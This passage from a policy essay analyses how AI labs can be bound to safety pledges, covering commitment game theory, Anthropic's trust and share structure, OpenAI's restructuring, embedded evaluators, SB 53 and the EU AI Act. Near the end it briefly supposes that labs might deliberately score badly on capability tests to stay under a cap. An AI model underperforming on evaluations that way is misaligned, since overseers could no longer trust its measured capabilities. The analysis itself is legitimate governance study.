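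A public contract is harder to analyse when it can be amended in secret. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models companies that announce their managers' contracts but can always revise them privately. Whether the announcement still influences rivals depends on whether the managers' actions are complements and whether a rival's action helps or harms the company. Publishing a bonus scheme or loan agreement is therefore not enough to bind a lab unless someone also certifies that no side letter has changed it.

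### Promising a minimum

Most pledges leave the lab some freedom. A promise to test for at least eight weeks, for example, allows the lab to test for nine. In the complements game this freedom does A no harm, because A is never tempted to do more than it promised. If A is bound to choose at least 5, it chooses exactly 5 and B responds with 3.5, just as if A had committed to exactly 5. A can still do more if it discovers that the danger is greater than it thought.

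*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) analyzes what a leader can gain when it can commit only to a set of actions and chooses from that set later. If the sets are unbroken ranges that together cover all possible actions without overlapping, the leader earns at least its lowest Nash payoff and at most its payoff from full commitment.

A leader that can commit to sets of actions with gaps in them may end up worse off than if it had no power to commit. In one duopoly example, the leader's Nash output is 5/11, but it must first commit either to the range from 1/8 to 1/3 or to everything outside that range. The second set includes 5/11, but also outputs of 1/8 and below. If the follower expects the leader to produce 1/8, it expands so much that 1/8 becomes the leader's best available choice. To avoid this, the leader commits to the first set and produces 1/3,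 earning about a third less than in the Nash outcome.

The damage depends on how strongly the players react to each other. Bizzotto and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games with a single Nash outcome, some set of commitments can push the leader below its Nash payoff if the product of the two best-response slopes at that outcome exceeds 1/2. The product is about 0.69 in their duopoly. In the complements game each slope is 1/2, so the product is 1/4, and their fuller analysis implies that no such set can push A below 12. A lab still has little reason to risk it, because a simple minimum is easier for rivals to understand than a menu of permitted behaviour and leaves them less room to expect the worst item on the menu.

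### Promised payments

A leader can do more if it can promise payments as well as commit to an action. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders that do both, with payments that depend on what everyone does. To get a particular response, the leader has to pay the follower the difference between what the follower would earn from its favourite response and what it would earn from the desired one. In one example, the leader earns nothing in the Nash outcome and can't get a positive payoff from either kind of promise alone, but it earns 1/3 by combining them.

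Payments could be very effective between labs that protect each other by being cautious. If A's caution is 5, B prefers 3.5. Raising B's caution to 4.5 would reduce B's payoff by only 1, because small departures from a best response make little difference to the lab that makes them, but it would increase A's payoff by 9. A could pay B slightly more than 1 and keep almost all of the remaining 8. In practice, A would need to be able to check B's caution, and A might dislike giving money to a competitor that could spend it on computing power.

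The promise to pay is itself time-inconsistent, since A would rather not pay once B has been careful. But it is easier to enforce than a general promise of restraint, because B knows whether the money has arrived and has a strong reason to sue if it hasn't.

A could also promise to compensate B if A breaks its own pledge. If A is sure to pay, any amount between 5.06 and 16.88 makes both labs want the pledge kept. Below that range, A would breach and pay. Above it, B would gain more from the compensation than it lost from the breach, so it would have a reason to provoke a breach or falsely claim one.

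### When sanctions help and when they go too far

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author with the race experiment described earlier, models pledges that carry sanctions. In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs to race for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but a disaster may wipe out everything the unsafe developer has earned. Over time, developers copy the strategies of those who do better.

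At that speed, safe behaviour prevails without intervention if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would do better as a group if they all acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Below 33%, they earn more in total by racing.

Han and colleagues first consider punishing every unsafe developer by slowing it down. If punishment sets the offender back a lot and the punisher only a little, it also stops developers from racing when the risk is low, an outcome they call over-regulation. If it sets both back equally, unsafe behaviour remains common across much of the middle range of risk.

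The model then lets each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe, and only those who agree and then cheat are punished. In the middle range, a strategy that combines three rules now does well: offer to pledge, stay safe only if the partner pledges too, and punish cheats. A developer that refuses to pledge can race without punishment, but it then faces a partner who also races. Unsafe behaviour becomes less common than under punishment alone, while developers still race when the risk is low. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. If punishment is inefficient, however, some developers pledge and cheat anyway.

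In the model, a race with a 30% risk of disaster can count as desirable, and preventing it as "over-regulation", because the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed. If the public also suffers, safety is worth enforcing at much lower levels of risk, and letting developers opt out is harder to defend. The model also assumes that a partner can see every breach and that nobody can amend a pledge or buy a release from it. Its case for punishing labs that break their pledges therefore applies only once the problems of verification and renegotiation are solved.

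### Tests for a real mechanism

Because a lab can choose the easiest way out of its pledge, a mechanism that fails any of the first six tests below may not bind it at all. The seventh test guards against binding the lab to a mistake.

1. Can an outsider prove a breach from something observable, and do so before the lab has collected most of the gain?
2. Does the probability of enforcement times the penalty exceed what the lab would gain by deviating at the closest point of the race, when the temptation is greatest?
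3. Would the enforcer be at least as well off after enforcing the pledge as after ignoring the breach?
4. Is amending the text as costly as breaking it, or slow enough for rivals to respond before the change takes effect?
5. Would whoever can release the lab be worse off if the lab relaxed for competitive reasons, by more than the lab could offer in return?
6. Can rivals see the whole arrangement, including any side agreement that changes it?
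7. Can the lab still drop a safeguard when evidence that persuades an independent judge shows that it does no good?

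## Binding a lab through its charter, its contracts and its evaluators

A lab acting alone can still give others some power over it by sharing control of its board, signing contracts, giving evaluators access, making statements that investors can sue over, and protecting staff who report it. Most existing arrangements make it harder for a lab to break a pledge in secret, but few make it harder to drop one openly.

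### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to be a holder that the lab cannot pay off. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and one empty seat in late October. The four were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who will know about time inconsistency from central banking. None of them is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. Their backgrounds matter if they ever have to judge whether a reason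 for dropping a safeguard is sound or just an excuse.

The Trust owns a single share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no vote on other stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering. The filing also says that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, a point noted in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, had described a Trust that could also block major decisions, on undisclosed terms. Unless such terms exist, trustees who think a model is too dangerous to release cannot forbid the release. They have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with people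 willing to overrule the chief executive.

The same is true of changes to the safety policy. The board only has to consult the Trust, so it can weaken the policy over the trustees' objections unless they change the board first. The Trust can veto risk reports that rely heavily on the danger from other labs. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer.

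The Trust's appointees seem to have held a majority on the board for only about a month. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops, the Trust fills four of the seven seats, but Vas Narasimhan took one of those in April and Jay Kreps resigned from another in May, leaving it vacant. With that seat empty, a vote that split the Trust's three directors from the other three would have been a tie, which Amodei, as chief executive, had the power to break.

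Anthropic's stockholders may be able to release the company from the Trust. The trust agreement is not public, but the Trust's own lawyers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe, and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The public offering changed who has the votes. The seven co-founders now jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and employees have their own share class, which votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

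Founders and employees gain financially if Anthropic relaxes a burdensome safeguard. By Lichtenberg's account, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for the offering. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company, the same share as the investor in the earlier example who would release the lab without payment. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and they may well care more about the mission than about the wealth they would keep. But the Trust is supposed to check them, and this makes it depend on their own restraint.

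The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence could grow later, perhaps after the most dangerous years have passed. There is no public sign that the Trust has removed a director or stopped a release, and it did not prevent the February 2026 rewrite.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

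Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. OpenAI's main company has had the same legal form since 2025. This legal form protects directors who want to keep an expensive pledge, because a stockholder would find it hard to sue them for sacrificing profit.

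It does much less to stop directors who want to drop one. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue over the balance the directors strike. Stockholders can, and the listing made this much easier for Anthropic's. In a private company, a group of stockholders needs 2% of all shares to sue, while in a listed company $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. But a court will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board that says it relaxed a safeguard to stay at the frontier, where it can do more good, has very likely struck a balance the law allows.

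The form also encourages some reporting. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, one of which is making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". The Trust adds a commentary, but Anthropic chose the headings and did the assessment itself.

### OpenAI's directors and two attorneys general

OpenAI's old structure gave a nonprofit board full legal control over the company. Fortune (2026) recounts that the directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. They had the right to enforce the mission, but enforcing it might have left them with almost no staff. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar threat if they replaced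 the board to stop a release.

Jesse Fried, a law professor, compares OpenAI's arrangement with the one at Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could pursue its social mission however much that hurt its owner, Unilever. He told Fortune that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement was "ill-considered" and that he had assumed nobody would copy it. He is probably right from an investor's point of view, but a binding mechanism needs directors who can ignore the owner's losses. Unilever still got around the directors. After they stopped sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales.

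OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure in October 2025, and they attached conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can order the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

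These conditions are stronger than Anthropic's structure in two ways. The committee can stop a particular model without replacing anyone, and OpenAI cannot drop the conditions on its own, because it agreed to them with attorneys general, who own no shares in the company and can take it to court.

The conditions specify who decides, though, but not what they must decide. If OpenAI weakens its Preparedness Framework and the committee agrees, the attorneys general have little to object to. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so it has more to spend on charity when OpenAI does well. The two states have other interests too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state as one of the gains from the deal. According to public accounts of OpenAI's delays in 2026, management held the models back, so outsiders have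 not yet seen the committee block a release that management wanted.

### Contracts that exist and contracts people have proposed

Frontier labs have already signed contracts that bind them tightly, but these mostly push them to go faster. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate, although revenue is growing fast. If Anthropic stopped training, it would still have to pay for the chips. It could use them to serve customers for a while, but during a long pause it would have to cover the same bills by selling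 older models.

Nothing comparable works in the opposite direction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. This helps to keep a deal from undermining the policy but gives the other party no right to enforce it. A customer could ask for that right through a warranty that the lab will follow its published policy. The warranty would have to name a particular version, or the lab could meet it by rewriting the policy. The customer could also waive the warranty, and many would do so to get a better model sooner.

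A *performance bond* is money that a company forfeits if it breaks a promise. Builders and mining companies post them routinely. No frontier lab has publicly posted one for a safety pledge, but we can estimate how large it would have to be. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so the company was worth around $1.4 trillion at the offering price. Suppose that breaking a pledge would raise this value by 1%, or $14 billion. If the company has an even chance of getting away with it, the bond has to exceed $28 billion to deter it.

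Anthropic could afford this. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering, which raised about another $79 billion before fees. Fixing the amount in dollars would be a mistake, however. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it published its first scaling policy in 2023, so the same 1% was then $40 million. A bond that size would have looked large then but would be negligible now. A bond made up of the lab's own shares would keep pace better with the company's value.

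The bond also needs a recipient who won't accept payment to release the lab from it. One option, from Schelling, is to spread the money among too many people to negotiate with. Companies already issue something similar for environmental targets. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds that paid investors more if it missed an emissions target. When it missed the 2023 target, the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point. Bondholders have no reason to waive the extra interest. But the penalties are small. A quarter of a point on Anthropic's $42 billion of chip notes would be about $105 million a year, less than a hundredth of the $14 billion in the example.

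With *escrow*, a third party holds the money, or something else the lab needs, until a condition is met. This removes the delay and doubt of suing for payment. But an escrow agent will normally hand everything back if both sides ask, so escrow binds the lab only if the other side would refuse to release it.

Insurance has developed a little further. Since 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has offered cover for AI agents that pass a safety audit. An insurer has reason to check what it is told, since it pays if the safeguards fail. But these policies cover ordinary losses by businesses that use AI, and no insurer could pay for the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. A lab also has little reason to insure against damage far greater than its own worth, because it could never pay that much anyway. This is one reason to agree with Mowshowitz (2026),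 who argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei's first proposal for pacing the frontier was for labs to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with employee-like access. Amodei says Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to see what is happening inside a model.

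| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with each |
| What they can publish | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto | Independent reports |
| What the lab can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |
| Power to stop training or a release | None announced | None announced |

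Anthropic's other evaluators see less than METR does and have more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements help most with secret breaches. METR's staff should be able to find out whether Anthropic is using a new model for research during its 14-day wait. If they reported a breach within days, reputation would become a much stronger deterrent.

But evaluators can pass on only what the lab lets them publish. Anthropic describes its power to redact as narrow, yet it redacted most of METR's best evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR's conclusions still appeared, and METR could say publicly that evidence had been redacted, but rivals had to take its word for much of what it concluded.

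Evaluators have less power than bank examiners. An examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to stop what it is doing and ultimately close it. If a lab carries on despite a critical report from METR, METR can only rely on the reaction of staff, customers and politicians. Labs also give evaluators access voluntarily and can presumably stop doing so, which gives an evaluator that values its access some reason to limit the objections it presses.

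The outside reviews in Anthropic's safety policy have a similar limit, because Anthropic may act before a reviewer comments. The reviewer receives the risk report, almost unredacted, within a week of the board receiving it, then asks questions and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it would like reviews to finish before the board considers a report, and that it may require this later. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

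So far, evaluators have most clearly changed what a lab says about itself. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, though the share sale may have influenced that declaration as much as METR did. No evaluator is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release at either company.

### What investors can sue over

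Once Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18, 2026, the company could be sued over its description of its own safety policy. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The damages cannot exceed what buyers paid, which was about $81 billion for the whole offering. The State of AI, a news site, argues that this liability gives the warnings in the prospectus a weight that Anthropic's earlier talk of catastrophe lacked, because talking about danger used to have no downside for the company and helped its brand.

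Rivals can therefore trust Anthropic's account of its practices more in a filing than in a blog post. The company would take a serious legal risk if it described its safeguards as working while secretly neglecting them.

That protection covers the truth of the statement on the day Anthropic made it. A company that honestly describes its policy in November and abandons it the following June has not misled anyone who bought in November, particularly if it said, as Anthropic does, that the policy was voluntary and might change. Securities law thus punishes a lab for lying about a pledge but not for later abandoning it. It also gives lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from the text, because a company can't be sued for breaking a promise it didn't make.

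Investors also need to have lost money before they can recover damages. If Anthropic drops a safeguard and gains on its rivals, its share price probably rises and investors have no loss to claim, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest when the lab is most tempted to relax. Investors would have a case only if an earlier statement had been misleading and the change also turned out badly, for example through an accident or a scandal that drove customers away.

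Whether stockholders would want Anthropic to keep its pledge depends on what else they own. In the game where caution is a complement, A's breach raises its own payoff by 5.06 and lowers B's by 16.88. Someone who owns only A wants the pledge broken, but someone with equal stakes in both, as an index fund might have, loses more on B than they gain on A and wants it kept. Many ordinary savers are in the second position, and they would also lose the rest of their savings in a real catastrophe.

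Holders of Anthropic's ordinary shares have at most 49.9% of the vote, and the company tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Google and Amazon mostly hold shares without votes. Google is also in an awkward position because it is Anthropic's investor, its supplier and one of its main rivals.

### Employees who can see a breach

Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect those who make them, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, in which people agree not to criticise the company, to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public.

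OpenAI's history shows why the last promise matters. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and threatened to cancel the shares that those who refused had already earned. A former employee who told the public about broken promises would have risked losing most of their savings. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and Altman apologised.

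Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material, and leaks are a real danger. But the change means fewer people can check the company's reasoning against what they see at work.

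The most serious dispute over what safety staff may tell outsiders took place at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

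Both accounts could be partly true. A lab must be able to punish people who mishandle secrets, especially when spies want its models, and an employee can break such a rule for good reasons. Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was. But whoever was right, if three safety specialists could lose their jobs over contact that at least one of them thought was part of his work, a cautious colleague will say less to evaluators.

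About five weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreement with METR and the other assessors. The agreement gives staff an approved group of outsiders to talk to, within an agreed scope. This may make such conversations safer, or make anything outside the scope look more like a breach of trust.

Employees' interests are also mixed. The State of AI cites an employee named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and told a newspaper that the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Many colleagues who feel the same way own shares whose value depends on the company keeping up with those competitors. At OpenAI in 2023, the strongest pressure anyone applied was the staff's threat to resign, which they used to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to restrain the company.

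## Binding every lab through law and agreement

A charter, contract or evaluator can give a lab more to lose by breaking its pledge, but its rivals stay free to race, so the lab's reason for breaking the pledge remains. A rule that applies to every lab limits the rivals too, so a lab that obeys it has less reason to fear that a competitor will use the delay to get ahead.

### When the rule binds the rival too

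In the game where caution is a complement, A could gain 5.06 by breaking a lone pledge of 5. If a law requires 5 from both labs, each earns 30 and could gain only 2.25 by cheating. The gain is smaller because a careful rival makes a lab's own caution more valuable, so a penalty less than half as large is enough to make A comply.

When caution is a substitute, a rule requiring 2.5 from both labs leaves each better off than the Nash outcome does. But each lab is more tempted to cheat under the rule than it would be if it alone had pledged 2.5.

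| | A's payoff if it complies | A's gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, A alone pledges 5 | 16.5 | 5.06 |
| Complements, both must choose 5 | 30 | 2.25 |
| Substitutes, A alone pledges 2.5 | 11.38 | 0.14 |
| Substitutes, both must choose 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.56 |

A common rule protects a lab from being overtaken, but it also gives the lab a chance to break the rule and overtake rivals who are holding back. Gan sees the same problem in the race for a prize. If every lab complies, none loses ground, but a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning. Somebody therefore has to enforce the rule in either case.

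The common rule that Gan found best for the labs makes the takeoff period almost four times as long, and few governments would accept it. A milder rule that delays the labs by at most a year still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a larger reduction than a single lab achieves by almost stopping.

### Laws that turn a framework into a duty

The main laws on frontier AI require labs to write safety frameworks and, in some cases, to follow them, but they do not limit how fast a lab develops its models.

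The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. A lab that doesn't follow its own framework therefore violates the law. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

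The fine is small, however. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) caps it at $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the earlier example, breaking a pledge raised Anthropic's value by $14 billion, so the state would have to prove 14,000 violations to take that gain away. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably deters a lab more than the fine.

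SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk who report violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among these recipients, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who told them that a lab was ignoring its framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

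The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, far less than $14 billion. But the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company much more than the fine.

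Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
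| What the lab must produce | Public framework and model reports | Public framework and model reports | Framework and model reports for the regulator, with public summaries where needed |
| Can the state punish a lab for breaking its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Only if this also breaches the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
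| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| How the lab can amend its framework | By itself, publishing the text and a reason within 30 days | As in California | By itself, if the result still satisfies the code; the regulator receives the new text |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), points out that California requires disclosure to the public, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators. Rivals learn more under California's approach and can then respond to what a lab promises. The European regulator can see more of the evidence, but rivals must trust the regulator to act on it.

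### Amending a framework that the law enforces

A lab that finds its framework inconvenient can change it before acting. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification," as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. The developer needs nobody's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could apparently justify a change by saying that its competitors are moving faster, as long as that was true.

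A lab also doesn't have to give rivals advance notice of a change, and they may learn of it up to a month after the lab has made it. A lab could relax a safeguard, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's policy is stricter about timing, since the company has promised to publish changes by the day they take effect.

The duty to give a reason still has some value. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it and cited no new evidence about insiders. If SB 53 had been in force and covered the change, Anthropic would have had to justify it publicly. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This makes it risky for a lab to present a competitive decision as a scientific one.

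Labs can also choose which promises go into the document the law enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework separate, partly to cover practices that go beyond what the law requires. The older document contains the promise behind OpenAI's August 2026 pause, to have safeguards at the Critical level even while a model is in development. The governance framework has no equally explicit rule for development. If OpenAI dropped that promise, it might not have to justify the change under SB 53.

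Labs understandably separate the documents, because a lab that puts an ambitious promise in the legal document risks a fine for missing it. It can avoid that risk by promising little there. As a result, the law most firmly binds labs to the promises they found easiest to make.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework. When a change is major, the company presents it to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes its reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require either body's consent.

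The European code limits amendments more than California's law does, because a lab can rewrite its own framework but not the code. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must address, so OpenAI's governance framework includes it. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and doubts that testing models before release is the best remedy, so the code has kept manipulation in the company's commitments without securing a strong safeguard. The code also leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

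### What a court can do with a pledge

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 seek to restrain labs under existing law. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

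Neither case, as reported, depends on a broken pledge, but a pledge could support such a claim in several ways, the simplest being deception. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which can be punished under the state's consumer laws if it is false. By the same reasoning, a lab that advertised safeguards it was not using could be liable. As under securities law, a lab that meant its promise and later changed its mind would be much harder to sue.

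Privacy law has gone further, and is one of the few areas where American regulators have stopped a company from escaping a promise by amending it after others had relied on it. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information but later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. The Commission treated this as unfair to customers who had handed over their data under the old promise. This precedent fits safety pledges badly, because most of the people a pledge protects are members of the public who gave the lab nothing in return.

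Breaking a pledge can also be evidence of negligence. Courts often let a jury consider whether a company followed its own safety rules, though those rules alone do not define reasonable care. This gives a pledge more legal force after an accident, but it also gives lawyers another reason to advise against publishing strict promises. Similarly, executives who see their warnings quoted in the nonprofits' complaint may give fewer of them.

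The nonprofits' claim is hard to establish because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, although courts have counted some of the resources that organisations spend responding to a practice. If they won, an injunction would bind all five defendants to the same rule. The nonprofits would also be fairly well suited to enforcing it, since a group that exists to protect the public loses something when the labs relax their precautions. California's suit covers only OpenAI. It can discourage carelessness at other labs that expect similar treatment, but it does not require anything of them.

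### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
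- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

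Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Making the accord legally binding would not change this. Its audits could still lower the risk by leading labs to do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by speeding up. In Gan's model, if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

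The model probably exaggerates this reaction. Its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they are willing to take all of their customers' computing power for research, whereas real labs need revenue to pay their bills. A fall from 75% to 54% would also be a large achievement for a voluntary accord, but this accord does not require labs to spend more on safety.

Gan finds that labs would also slow down as much as under the best common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. In practice, labs would publish late or keep their best work secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

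### Proposals to limit speed and capability

Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (models building better models without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. The first three resemble the accord and existing laws, and only the last two would directly limit how fast rivals can move.

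A law requiring every lab to observe Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove the main weakness of the voluntary version, which is that Anthropic can cancel the wait if a rival releases a stronger model. Under the law, the rival would also have to wait before using its own model for research. An evaluator inside each lab could check compliance with a 14-day wait more easily than compliance with a vaguer duty to keep risk acceptable. But the law would have to define which models advance the frontier, and labs would have a reason to avoid the wait by describing a new model as a minor update.

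Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. These points matter for commitment because a weak federal law that displaced the states' laws would release every lab from its duties at once.

According to Lotz, the limits on AI's intelligence that Altman and Brockman propose would change over time. Such a cap would let slower labs catch up while the leader waited, so reaching it first would be worth less. But it might not slow the race below the cap, and labs would have a reason to deliberately score badly on tests of how close they were to it. Labs that had reached the cap would also put pressure on whoever could raise it.

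### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

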